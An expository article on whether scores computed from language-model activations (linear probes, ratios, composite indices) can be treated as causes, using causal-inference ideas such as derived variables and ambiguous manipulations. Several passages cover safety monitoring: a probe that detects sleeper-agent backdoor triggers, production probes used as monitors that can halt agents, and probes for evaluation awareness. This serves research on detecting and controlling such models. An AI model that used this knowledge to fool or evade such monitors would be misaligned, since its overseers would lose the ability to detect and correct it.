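# Can a score computed from a model's activations be a cause? Probe scores, ratios and composite indices in interpretability research

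## Scores computed from activations, and what it means to call one a cause

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Much of it uses numbers calculated from the network's internal state, such as a score for how strongly a language model's internal state points towards "true" or "refuse". When such a number correlates with the model's behaviour, researchers often say that it explains or causes that behaviour. Causal inference, the branch of statistics that distinguishes causes from correlations, has long dealt with the same step in medicine and social science, for numbers such as total cholesterol, waist-to-hip ratio or a score for how socially integrated a person is.

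### Activations and the numbers computed from them

Each layer of a network takes a list of numbers, combines them using weights set during training, and passes on a new list. An *activation*, written h, is the list the network holds at one layer and one position while it processes an input. A language model first splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words), then computes an activation for every token at every layer. In Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, each activation has 4,096 numbers.

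Most current language models are transformers, in which a layer adds to the activation instead of replacing it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step from one layer to the next as

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

where the attention block brings in information from other tokens and the MLP block (for multi-layer perceptron) transforms what is already there. The running vector to which every layer adds is the *residual stream*. Unrolling the formula shows that the activation at any layer equals the vector for the input token plus everything that the blocks up to that point have written. A number read off the residual stream therefore rarely belongs to one part of the network.

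The usual tool for reading it is the *linear probe*, a small model that a researcher trains to predict some property of the input from the activation. The researcher collects activations with known labels and adjusts a list of weights w and a constant b until the probe score

s = w·h + b

predicts the labels as well as it can. For a worked case, take a toy network from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), which has two yes-or-no inputs and an inner activation of only two numbers. On the input (0, 1) these are h₁ = −0.34 and h₂ = 0.94. Suppose someone has fitted a probe with weights w = (2, 1) and b = 0.1. Its score is 2 × (−0.34) + 1 × 0.94 + 0.1 = 0.36.

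A *derived score* is any number that a researcher computes from activations by a fixed formula. Probe scores are one kind, and ratios are another. In the toy network, h₁² is about 0.12 and the two squares add up to about 1, so about 12% of the activation's squared length lies in h₁. Researchers use such shares on real models too. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of its edits removed 5.7% of the length of the residual stream, as evidence that the edit was small. A *composite index* is a weighted combination of several scores, reported as one number. For example, averaging the probe score and the 12% share gives 0.24. A safety team also creates a composite index if it combines a deception score, a refusal score and a few ratios into a single "risk index".

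### Causal graphs, interventions and confounding

In a *causal graph*, the nodes are variables, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first is a direct cause of the second. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) call a node between an input and an output a mediator. Much interpretability work is a search for mediators.

An *intervention* tests whether an arrow exists by changing one part of the system from outside and leaving the rest to run as before. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, do(Z = z) means that Z is set to the value z regardless of its usual causes. On the graph, this removes the arrows into Z and keeps the arrows out of it.

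Observation alone cannot establish that a score is a cause because of *confounding*, where two things occur together because a third causes both. Grey hair predicts death within ten years because age contributes to both, but dyeing the hair does not lower the risk. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, give an equivalent example for a network, in which an activation predicts refusal very well, but an earlier layer encodes another concept that affects both the activation and the refusal. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) describes the resulting gap between probe and intervention as omitted-variable bias, the error a regression makes when it leaves out a variable correlated with both the predictor and the outcome. In ordinary data, other parts of the activation vary with the score. An edit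 along the probe's direction changes only that direction, so the probe and the intervention need not agree.

A neural network is unusually convenient for causal analysis because it is already a causal model. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes a small one as three equations: H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂). The input X comes from outside, and the rest of the network is deterministic, so a given input and intervention always produce the same output. If a model draws random numbers, the draws can be treated as further inputs. Each activation is a node that a researcher can overwrite during a run. In the toy network, the input (0, 1) produces an output of −1.2, which counts as "false" because it is below zero. Overwriting h₁ with 1.34 while leaving h₂ alone changes the output to 0.48, or "true". The effect of that intervention on that input is therefore 1.68, computed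 exactly rather than estimated statistically.

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) notes that causal analysis of a neural network reverses the usual problem. An epidemiologist knows what the variables mean but has to guess at the causal structure, whereas a network's structure is fully known but its parameters have no obvious meaning. The Stanford AI Lab makes a similar point in a blog post, which says that someone can trace every operation of a network and still not know whether it treats all groups fairly or is safe to deploy.

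A causal link between two neurons is not very informative by itself. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) points out that in a plain feedforward network, intervening on a neuron reveals a link to every neuron downstream of it, which only reproduces the wiring diagram. Researchers compute scores because the interesting causal claims are about larger, more meaningful quantities.

### Predicting, changing, explaining

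"The refusal score drives refusals" can mean at least three things, and each needs different evidence. Joshi and colleagues sort these meanings by Pearl's ladder of association, intervention and counterfactual, and insist that evidence from a lower rung does not support a claim on a higher one.

The weakest reading is that the score *predicts* the behaviour, meaning that the model refuses most prompts with a high score. A probe that is accurate on new prompts establishes this. Its accuracy shows that refusal can be decoded from the layer, but not whether any later layer uses what the probe decodes.

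On a stronger reading, calling a score a cause means that *changing* the score changes the behaviour. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, report a probe that predicts well but fails this test. They trained probes to read a person's year of birth from Llama-2-7B's activation at the last token of the name, using 8,000 prompts about people born in the twentieth century. One probe was an ordinary least-squares fit, and another had a penalty on large weights. The plain fit predicted birth years better, with a mean squared error of 0.067 against 0.251. They then took the activation for, say, someone born in the 1920s, replaced its component along the probe's direction with that of someone born in the 1980s, and checked whether the model's predicted decade changed to match. The error was 7.1 with the penalised probe and 13.7 with the plain one, which is the same as with no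 intervention.

Some of this contrast comes from the method. They measured prediction error on the same data they used for fitting, which favors the plain probe, and they chose the strength of the penalty by how well the intervention worked. But the same contrast appeared in a toy transformer where the data contained every possible sequence of up to eight tokens, so overfitting to a sample cannot fully explain it. The two properties can also appear at different times. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) measures how well a probe can read an answer separately from the effect of adding the probe's direction to the activation, and reports that representations become readable before they become causal.

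The strongest reading is that the score *explains* why this output occurred on this input. On this reading, the model complied with a particular harmful request and would have refused it had the score been higher. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) sets out the standard method for such counterfactuals: infer the outside conditions from what was observed, then apply the intervention under those same conditions. The first step is nearly impossible for a medical patient, but for a network the outside condition is the prompt, which can be run again.

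Even so, a single rerun can mislead. *The Hydra Effect* reports experiments on a 7-billion-parameter language model in which the researchers knocked out one attention layer by replacing its output with its output from a different prompt. In several runs, a later attention layer increased its own contribution and partly made up for the loss. Someone who checked only whether the model's output changed would conclude that the first layer had mattered little, even though it had contributed a good deal in the undisturbed run. Conversely, a successful intervention shows only that one route is enough to shift the output, and other routes may do the same.

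Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as claiming more than the method supported. This figure depends on reading verbs like "encodes" and "mediates" as causal. Some authors use those verbs loosely, so the figure is better evidence of how papers are worded than of wrong results.

### What "set the score" can mean

Changing an activation and observing the effect is a precisely defined intervention. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a typical causal question about a network: what would it output if one forced a given activation to a chosen value? This question has exactly one answer for each input.

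The toy network computes h₁ and h₂, but the person who fitted the probe calculates the score s = 2h₁ + h₂ + 0.1 outside the network. On the causal graph, arrows run from h₁ and h₂ into s, and no arrow runs out of it. Literally intervening on s means replacing its recorded value, 0.36, with another number, which has no effect on the network. There could be exceptions if a later layer's weights happened to match the probe's, but nothing in the training of a probe makes them match. Mueller and colleagues note that finding directions that do not line up with single neurons generally requires an external module, such as a classifier, that was never part of the network's computation.

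Setting a score to 3.72 can only mean changing the activations so that the formula gives 3.72. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes experiments of this kind on a model that receives the transcript of a board game. The experimenter edits the activation until a probe decodes a board that differs from the real one at a chosen square, then checks whether the model's moves are legal on the altered board.

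The formula does not determine which change to the activations should produce a given score. In the toy network, (1.34, 0.94) and (−0.34, 4.30) both give a score of 3.72, as does every other point on the line through them. If these alternatives have different effects on the output, the instruction to set the score to 3.72 is an *ambiguous manipulation*, and "the effect of the score" has no single value.

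Tiwari and colleagues show that the edit that changes a probe's score most need not be the one that changes the model's behaviour most. They analysed a truth probe on Google's Gemma-2-9B using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of learned directions called features. Removing features that the probe weighted heavily, but that the model's answer was not especially sensitive to, shifted the probe's score by a relative 0.24 and flipped the model's true-or-false answer on 6% of statements. Removing features that ranked high on both counts shifted the score by only 0.05, but flipped 13% of answers with 16 features removed and 27% with 54. Removing random features flipped 1%. It would be hard to assign the truth score a single effect from these results.

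How much this matters depends on what the score is for. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists monitoring and control among the field's main goals. For monitoring, a score that only predicts can be enough. Barez and colleagues describe a detector for "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. The detector uses a direction found only by contrasting prompts in which the model answers yes or no when asked whether it is doing something dangerous. Its score ranked triggered inputs above untriggered ones more than 99% of the time. Such a score doesn't have to cause anything to be useful for detection, though the detector may stop working if the inputs change and the correlation changes with them.

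Control has stricter requirements. Someone who adds a vector to the activations to make a model refuse more needs the change to work and needs to know which change produced the effect. Explanation has the strictest requirements. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a model that refuses a request and may have responded to the request's toxicity or merely to its mention of a demographic group. A probe score might be high in both cases, but one would expect the refusals to generalise safely only in the first.

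To judge a claim that a score is a cause, a researcher first examines the score's formula and the quantities that go into it. The next step is to check whether all the permitted ways of setting the score have the same effect. The researcher then chooses an intervention inside the model, and may also test the score as a variable in a simpler causal model of the network. Ratios and composite indices need extra care because quite different changes in their parts can produce the same change in the score. Finally, the researcher runs controls and reports the result in line with published standards.

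## Writing down what a score is computed from

Epidemiologists have a method for putting calculated quantities into a causal graph that applies to probe scores almost unchanged. *Depicting deterministic variables within directed acyclic graphs* (Berrie, Arnold and colleagues, 2024) calls a variable "derived" if researchers create it from one or more others by a formula, such as body mass index (BMI) from weight and height. In this method, the researcher first draws a graph with the derived variable and all of its components, then explicitly chooses whether the question concerns the derived variable or the components.

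### Drawing a score with its components

A double outline on the graph marks a variable whose components fully determine its value. The arrows into it have double lines because they represent a calculation. Berrie and colleagues draw the arrows out of it as dashed lines because a derived variable has no effect beyond the effects of its components. Any effect of BMI on heart disease, for example, comes from weight and height, though people may still find it useful to talk about the effect of BMI.

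This seems to favour using the components every time, and a standard algorithm does delete derived variables from the graph, since the remaining variables carry the same information. Berrie and colleagues think the choice should depend on why someone created the variable. If BMI is meant to summarise weight and height together, it may be reasonable to keep it and study it. If it is meant to measure weight while allowing for height, the researcher wants to know the effect of weight among people of the same height, and the analysis should include the two measurements separately. Adolphe Quetelet, who devised the index in 1832, reported only that weight increases roughly with the square of height, so the history of BMI doesn't show which purpose it was meant to serve.

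For a probe score, the components are the numbers in the activation at one layer and one token position. A double-lined arrow runs from each number to the score s. Solid arrows run from the same numbers through the later layers to the output, and a dashed arrow runs from s to the output. The record should also include the weights w, the constant b, and the prompts the researcher used to fit them.

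With 4,096 components, such a graph is correct but hard to use. Tiwari and colleagues wrote their truth probe in terms of larger components, the features of a sparse autoencoder. If feature i has activity fᵢ and direction dᵢ, then

s ≈ f₁(w·d₁) + f₂(w·d₂) + …

so each feature's contribution is its activity times its alignment with the probe. Alignment alone turned out to be a poor guide. Removing the 16 features best aligned with the probe flipped the model's true-or-false answer on 6.1% of statements, whereas removing 16 features chosen for both alignment and activity flipped 17.6%. A useful list of components therefore records how much each one varies as well as its weight. The features are also only an approximation. The activations rebuilt from them had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with the originals, so some of what the probe measures is missing from the list.

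### Holding a score and its components in one model

An ordinary causal model has an equation for each variable it explains, and a researcher may replace any combination of these equations with fixed values. Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock (2023), in *Causal Models with Constraints*, point out that this allows impossible values when a model contains both a total and its parts. For example, someone could set two kinds of cholesterol to 120 and 70 but their total to 180 instead of 190. They add constraints that specify which values can occur together. Some variables then need no equation, because a constraint determines their values.

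Their simplest example has two researchers studying heatstroke, one recording temperature in Celsius (TC) and the other in Fahrenheit (TF). The combined model has the constraint TF = 1.8 × TC + 32. An equation determines TC from the weather, but TF has no equation of its own. A patient suffers heatstroke if TC is at least 40. If the weather makes TC 35, then TF is 95 and the patient does not suffer heatstroke.

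Setting TC to 40 replaces the equation for TC. The constraint then makes TF 104, and the patient suffers heatstroke, as expected. Setting TF to 104 leaves the equation for TC in force, which keeps TC at 35, but the constraint allows a TF of 104 only when TC is 40. The model therefore has no solution, and any claim about the result is true only because no case contradicts it.

The missing step is to *disconnect* a variable, Beckers and colleagues' term for removing its equation and letting the constraint determine its value. If the researcher disconnects TC and sets TF to 104, the constraint gives TC = (104 − 32)/1.8 = 40, and the patient suffers heatstroke. Changing the Fahrenheit reading affects the patient only if the Celsius reading can change with it.

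The toy network has the same structure, with the formula for the probe score as its constraint. The constraint has no solution if s is set to 3.72 while the input still fixes h₁ and h₂. Disconnecting only h₁ from the input gives (h₁, h₂) = (1.34, 0.94), disconnecting only h₂ gives (−0.34, 4.30), and disconnecting both allows any point on the line through those two points. One point on that line, about (−4.73, 13.09), keeps the activation's original direction but makes it almost fourteen times as long. The temperature example involved no such choice, because each Fahrenheit value corresponds to exactly one Celsius value. For a probe on Llama-2-7B, the constraint is one equation in 4,096 unknowns. A report that someone "set the score" is incomplete without a list of the components that were free to change.

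The graph and the constraint model differ on whether a researcher can change the score alone. On the graph, a researcher can cut the double-lined arrows and overwrite s without changing anything else. The constraint model rules this out because s and the activation describe the same state. Spirtes takes the second view in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*. He calls variables like s redescriptions of the original ones and denies that the originals cause them, since the two hold at the same moment and nobody can set them independently. The graph suits a score stored in a researcher's log file, and the constraint model suits an experiment that edits activations to reach a target score. In both, the score adds no separate causal path to the network's output.

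### What reads the score

A later component of a network *reads* a score if the component's calculation depends on the same combination of numbers as the score. Training a probe does not ensure this. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) notes that a direction can be decodable at a site whose output is not sensitive to it.

*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) studies a recurrent network that solves Sudoku puzzles and mazes. The network keeps two internal states, and interventions showed that they play unequal causal roles. Yet linear probes could recover task variables from both, including which Sudoku cells were given as clues and which rows broke the rules. Some of these variables were decodable from the earliest states because they came directly from the input. An activation can contain information that the network has stopped using or never used.

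At the other extreme, a later component may compute the score itself. Each neuron in an MLP block first computes a weighted sum of the activation's entries, which has the same form as a probe score. If the neuron's weights point in the same direction as w, this sum equals the score up to a scale factor and an added constant. The graph then needs a node for the sum, with a solid arrow to whatever the neuron affects. The researcher's number is still only a record of a quantity that the network uses.

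Real probes probably fall somewhere in between. Tiwari and colleagues compared the 200 features best aligned with the truth probe to the 200 features to which the model's answer was most sensitive. The two lists shared 22 features, compared with about 2.4 expected by chance. So the later layers used part of what the probe measured, but most of the features that weighed heavily in the probe were not among those that mattered most for the answer.

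A score can also become a cause when something outside the network reads it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how researchers turned probes from diagnostic tools into active safety monitors. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) proposes a monitor for AI agents that might disclose protected information, with a lenient threshold that sends a single action for review and a strict one that halts the agent. Here a solid arrow does leave s. If someone overwrote the recorded score with a number above the strict threshold, the agent would stop even though its activations were unchanged. Because the monitor receives only the score, it responds the same way to all activations that produce the same number.

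*Detection Without Correction* (2026) tested probes for hallucination, the production of false statements, on seven models. Steering along the probe direction did not correct the errors in any of them. The paper still describes a use for the probes in systems that must flag a risky answer before generating any text. There, the score can prevent a false answer by triggering a review, though raising or lowering it inside the model would not make the answer true.

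The causal claim is then about the whole alarm system, including the threshold and whatever happens after an alarm. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) distinguishes a probe's accuracy, which concerns what can be read from the activations, from whether an alarm policy meets requirements for risk and usefulness once its decision rule is fixed. High probe accuracy therefore doesn't show that the policy meets those requirements.

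### Correlations that come from the arithmetic

Drawing the components also reveals correlations that the calculation creates. Berrie and colleagues call a correlation a *tautological association* when it arises because one variable is a component of the other or the two share a component. Such a correlation is not statistically wrong, but it is a mistake to give it a causal explanation.

Two probe scores from the same activation are computed from the same components, including the activation's length. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) expresses the projection of an activation onto a direction as the activation's length times the direction's length times the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose three activations point in the same direction but have lengths 1, 2 and 4, and we project them onto two probe directions of length 1, with cosines of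 0.5 and 0.3. The first score is 0.5, 1 and 2, and the second is 0.3, 0.6 and 1.2. Their correlation is exactly 1 because only the activation's length varies. If the scores were labelled "deception" and "refusal", a reader could easily mistake this correlation for one causing the other.

How much this matters in practice depends on how much activation lengths vary. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) found much more variation in Google's Gemma models than in Llama or Qwen, and large differences between early and later token positions. In the same paper, probes trained to detect concepts from length alone stayed near chance, while probes trained on activations rescaled to length 1 did about as well as ordinary ones. Length also seems to affect the network's output less than it affects the score. In a test at layer 18 in *Size Doesn't Matter*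 (2026), replacing an activation's length changed the model's output distribution about a tenth as much as replacing its direction. Dividing each score by the activation's length removes the problem in the example, although Karl Pearson warned in 1897 that a shared denominator can make unrelated quantities correlate.

Scores can share components in other ways. Spirtes analyzes two variables with the same form as a pair of probe scores, 2h₁ + h₂ and h₁ + 2h₂. If h₁ and h₂ are independent and each has variance 1, both scores have variance 5 and their covariance is 4, so their correlation is 0.8. Neither score causes the other. On Spirtes's view there isn't a hidden common cause either, because h₁ and h₂ are components of the scores.

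Another common case is the change in a score between two layers. Let s₁ be the score at the earlier layer and s₂ the score at the later one, with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation r. Clifton and Clifton (2019), in *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score*, give the correlation between the change and the starting score, here in the notation for layers:

corr(s₂ − s₁, s₁) = (rσ₂ − σ₁) / √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

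If the two readings are independent and equally variable, r is 0 and the formula gives −1/√2, or about −0.71. High starting scores then tend to fall and low ones to rise. This pattern comes entirely from subtracting s₁ and then comparing the result with s₁, though a researcher might mistake it for a mechanism that corrects extreme values. The medical statistician P. D. Oldham warned about the same effect in 1962. *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule* concludes that, when the readings are uncorrelated, the value to test against is −0.71 rather than zero.

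Independent readings are plausible when a researcher trains a separate probe at each layer and both probes mostly pick up noise, but less plausible when the same probe is used at two layers of a residual stream. Each layer adds to the activation, so s₂ − s₁ is exactly the probe's reading of what the blocks in between have added. If what they add does not depend on s₁, the change is uncorrelated with s₁. A correlation of −0.71 with equal variances would mean that the blocks had erased the starting score, which would be a finding about the network. The right comparison value therefore depends on how the two scores were produced. With r = 0.9 and equal spread, the formula gives −0.22. If the later score has one and a half times the spread, it gives +0.47.

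Change scores can also mislead as outcomes. Tennant, Arnold and colleagues (2021), in *Analyses of ‘change scores’ do not estimate causal effects in observational data*, show that the apparent effect can even have the opposite sign to the true one, because the change score combines the effects on the earlier and later measurements. Suppose rewording a prompt raises s₁ by 2 and s₂ by 1.5. The change score falls by 0.5, although the rewording raised the score at both layers. This problem doesn't arise if the researcher edits the activation between the two layers, because the edit leaves s₁ unchanged and the effect on the change score equals the effect on s₂. Tennant and colleagues likewise accept change scores in randomised experiments, where the treatment is unrelated to the starting value.

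### The prompt as a common cause

Confounding is another source of correlation. The network in Asiaee's equations is deterministic, so without interventions or random sampling, a score and a behaviour can be correlated only because prompts differ. The graph therefore needs a node for each relevant feature of the prompt, with arrows to the components of the score and a path to the behaviour. Berrie and colleagues add that a researcher has to deal with confounding for every component, since a feature may affect some components but not others.

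Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, show how strong such confounding can be. They gave 750 questions to Qwen3-14B from three benchmarks, one each for deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning (abductive reasoning means choosing the best explanation for some observations). A linear probe at layer 32 of 40 identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. But each type came from a single benchmark with its own wording and layout, so the probe could have been identifying the benchmark.

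The model's accuracy also varied with the benchmark. It answered 73.2% of the deductive questions correctly, against 93.6% and 91.2% for the other two types. High "deductive" scores from the probe would therefore be associated with lower accuracy, by about 19 percentage points. Deductive reasoning might be hard for the model, or this benchmark might just have harder questions.

Sahoo and colleagues then used regression to remove the benchmark's identity, the number of answer options and the length of the response from the activations. The probe's accuracy fell to about 33.5%, which is chance level for three reasoning types. This doesn't show that format explains the entire separation, as they conclude, because benchmark and reasoning type coincided perfectly. Removing all linear information about one was bound to remove it for the other, whether or not the model represents reasoning types.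 Their steering experiment is more informative, though small. Pushing activations from one type towards another did not work significantly better than pushing them in random directions. The reported p-value of 0.286 means that 5 of the 20 random directions did at least as well.

A better design varies the format separately from the property of interest. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) did this for probes meant to detect whether a model represents its prompt as a test. The researchers rewrote ordinary prompts in a benchmark format, for instance as multiple-choice questions, and a standard probe labelled 94.5% of them as tests. Rewriting the prompts in an academic tone had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to layout more than to style. A probe trained on both test and ordinary prompts in both formats classified the rewritten prompts correctly.

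Prompts also affect a score through the direction w, because the researcher uses them to find it. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) computed directions by subtracting the average activation on prompts framed as ordinary use from the average on prompts framed as tests. He kept the task text identical and paired each of six test framings with each of six ordinary-use framings, which gave 36 directions per model. Two directions computed from the same pair of framings on different halves of the tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs averaged 0.37.

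The choice of framing could reverse a conclusion about model size. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between size and how well the direction separated tests from ordinary use was +0.94 with one pair of framings and −0.82 with another. Four models is a small sample, but results of both signs also appeared in two other model families. Noël wrote the framings himself, so their spread may not match that of framings written by other researchers, although two published results with opposite signs both fell within his range. He estimates that a comparison between models using a single pair of framings would have a reliability of about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, even with unlimited test items. Averaging over many framings could raise it to about 0.54.

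## Checking whether setting the score has a single effect

### Total cholesterol

Total cholesterol is the standard example of a derived variable that researchers treated as a single cause. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) describes experiments that assigned patients to diets meant to raise or lower the total. Some found that a higher total reduced heart disease, and others found that it increased it. The total is the sum of LDL (low-density lipoprotein), which promotes heart disease, and HDL (high-density lipoprotein), which protects against it. Two diets can therefore raise the total by the same amount but have opposite effects on heart disease.

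Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, work through the case with invented numbers. HDL is high in 20% of people and LDL in 40%, independently of each other. The total is low when both are low, high when both are high, and medium when only one is high. They give two versions of the risk of heart disease:

| HDL | LDL | Total | Risk, version A | Risk, version B |
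|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| high | low | medium | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| low | high | medium | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| high | high | high | 0.3 | 0.8 |

In version A, a medium total can come from either high HDL with low LDL, which gives a risk of 0.1, or low HDL with high LDL, which gives a risk of 0.8. The risk in the whole population is about 0.48, so setting the total to medium might lower the risk or raise it. The manipulation is ambiguous, and a more precise target wouldn't help because the target was already exact.

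A researcher asked how a medium total cholesterol affects heart disease could give the range (0.1 or 0.8), assign probabilities to the different ways of reaching that total and work from those, or answer "can't tell". Spirtes and Scheines consider all of these reasonable. They call it misleading to give one number without warning that others are possible, but a randomised trial does this. If the trial drug happens to raise HDL, the trial measures 0.1 accurately, but its data don't show that another drug with the same effect on the total would lead to 0.8. An experiment that steers a model with a single vector has the same limitation.

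In version B, both realisations of a medium total give a 0.3 probability of heart disease. Setting the total then has a *determinate effect* on heart disease, meaning that all permitted realisations change the outcome equally. Its effect on another outcome can still be ambiguous. In both versions, HDL alone causes what Spirtes and Scheines call Disease 1, with a probability of 0.9 when HDL is high and 0.2 when it is low. A medium total can therefore give either probability. This is why Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, insists that researchers state an intervention relative to an outcome. For example, a truth score could have a determinate effect on whether a model answers "true" and an ambiguous effect on the length of its answer.

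Ambiguity also causes trouble in studies without experiments. Casini, Moneta and Capasso (2021), in *Variable Definition and Independent Components*, consider a researcher who records only total cholesterol, Disease 1 and a second disease that LDL causes. The two diseases are unrelated in the population because HDL and LDL are independent. They become related among people with the same total, because anyone in that group with higher HDL must have lower LDL. Standard algorithms that infer causal graphs from such patterns output arrows from both diseases to total cholesterol, which reverses the direction of causation. The same error could occur with a probe score that mixes two features, each of which causes a different behaviour.

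### The condition for a linear readout

In the simplest case, the score s = w·h and the output y = c·h are both linear in the activations h, where the weights c describe the readout. Two activation vectors with the same score differ by some vector v with w·v = 0, and their outputs differ by c·v. Setting the score therefore has a single effect only if c·v is zero for every v perpendicular to w, which requires c to be a multiple of w. If c = λw, raising the score by one unit raises the output by λ, whichever components of h change.

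Tsao, Muandet and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Aggregation*, reach the same condition for treatments that economists measure as totals, such as years of education or gross domestic product. In their model, the total is α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + … and the components affect the outcome with strengths β₁, β₂ and so on. An intervention that raises the total by one unit changes component j by some amount dⱼ, where α₁d₁ + α₂d₂ + … = 1. The effect on the outcome is

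β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + …

which varies with the choice of d unless the βs are proportional to the αs. Tsao and colleagues consider this condition so strong that it makes the aggregation close to trivial.

A network with two activation numbers shows what happens when the condition fails. Let s = h₁ + h₂ and y = 3h₁ − h₂, so w is (1, 1) and c is (3, −1). The activation starts at (1, 1), where the score and the output are both 2. There are many ways to raise the score to 4, including these:

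| Change | New activation | Score | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ alone | (3, 1) | 4 | 8 |
| h₂ alone | (1, 3) | 4 | 0 |
| both equally | (2, 2) | 4 | 4 |

The output y equals s + 2(h₁ − h₂). If h₁ and h₂ are equal on every natural prompt, the second term is always zero there, and the score predicts the output perfectly. A researcher might test this prediction by moving the activation along w from (1, 1) to (2, 2). The output would rise to 4, as predicted. The other two changes show that a score of 4 does not always produce an output of 4, but neither resulting activation occurs on natural prompts, so collecting more prompts would not reveal the problem.

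This failure is easy to mistake for confounding. If the researcher raises only h₁, the output rises three times as fast as the observational data suggest, and the researcher would naturally suspect that a third variable distorted those data. If the researcher raises both numbers equally, the experiment matches the data and the relation appears unconfounded, even though the network and the data are the same as before. Dong points out that adjusting for confounders cannot repair an association that comes from a poor choice of variable. The remedy is to replace the total with its components.

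When two variables are averages, even the direction of causation between them can depend on which components are changed. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) gives an example with four variables, in which X₁ influences Y₁ and Y₂ influences X₂. Raising the average of the Xs through X₁ changes the average of the Ys, but raising it through X₂ does not. Conversely, raising the average of the Ys through Y₂ changes the average of the Xs. A network can have this structure when researchers average scores over layers, for example if one score averages layers 1 and 4 and another averages layers 2 and 3.

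### Changing the score and nothing else

Spirtes shows that whether an action changes one variable alone depends on which other variables are in the description. The activation can be described completely by s together with h₂, h₁ or h₁ − h₂, and each choice makes a different change in the table the one that changes only the score. If the description consists of s and h₂, changing s alone means holding h₂ fixed, which leads to (3, 1). If it consists of s and h₁, the result is (1, 3), and if it consists of s and h₁ − h₂, the result is (2, 2).

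Spirtes's example is a variable that records whether two yes-or-no variables agree. Someone can turn disagreement into agreement by changing either one, and because the two are symmetric, there is no reason to prefer changing one over the other. Spirtes adds in passing that the problem does not seem to arise for linear models with normally distributed variables. The toy network appears to be a counterexample, since the calculation does not depend on the distribution of h, and the model in *Lost in Aggregation* is also linear.

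Holding one component fixed does not solve the problem either. Dong observes that intervening on a total while holding one of its two components fixed is the same as intervening on the other. The result is a valid causal effect of h₁, not of the score.

Moving along w is easier to defend as neutral because it is the shortest path to the target, but which path is shortest depends on the units. Suppose the network stored h₂ at twice its present size and the next layer halved the weight it gives to that number. The network's outputs would be the same on every prompt, but the shortest path to a score of 4 would now end at (2.6, 1.4) in the original units, where the output is 6.4 instead of 4. Moving along w therefore needs a justification, though a researcher may have good practical ones.

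### Which changes to permit

The linear condition is a special case of a more general condition, that *the output depends on h only through s over the permitted changes*. Any two permitted activations with the same score then lead to the same output, so the output is some function g(s), which does not have to be linear. For example, if y = (h₁ + h₂)², setting s has a determinate effect, but raising s from 2 to 4 adds 12 to the output and raising it from 4 to 6 adds 20. Tsao and colleagues also require a given increase in s to have the same effect from every starting value, since this is what people usually mean by a single linear effect.

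According to the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele (2018), a hypothetical intervention is ambiguous for a person if several states of the world fit its description and they don't all give that person the same outcome. It is ambiguous for a population if it is ambiguous for anyone in it. In a network, each prompt corresponds to a person. If setting a score has a single effect on each of 99 prompts but could have different effects on one more, the intervention is ambiguous for the whole set, though the researcher can still report a determinate effect on the 99.

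Whether setting the score has a single effect depends largely on which interventions are permitted. In the toy network, the effect is determinate if h₁ and h₂ must stay equal. Such restrictions are often legitimate. Rubenstein and colleagues give the example of a room where someone can remove the light bulbs but has no access to the switch and no curtains to draw. A model of the room only needs to cover what that person can do.

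But any score passes this check if the permitted changes are restricted narrowly enough. If the only permitted change is to add multiples of one vector that affects the score, each value of the score corresponds to exactly one activation, so two ways of setting the same value can't have different effects. In the toy network, the score has a determinate effect of 3 per unit when the change is a multiple of (1, 0), and −1 per unit when it is a multiple of (0, 1). A smooth response curve from steering with one vector is therefore no evidence that the score has a determinate effect.

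The purpose of the claim has to determine which changes are permitted. If a company plans to control a model by steering with one particular vector, the permitted changes are those made by steering with that vector, and the claim should name it. If the claim is meant to explain ordinary behaviour, the permitted changes should at least cover the different activations that ordinary prompts produce at each score. A claim can also be limited to certain cases. Dong gives the example of biodiversity, which correlates with the stability of ecosystems but has no single effect on it, because equally diverse habitats can differ in how their species interact. Among habitats with similar interactions, biodiversity may still be a well-defined cause. Similarly, a probe score might have a single effect among prompts of one kind.

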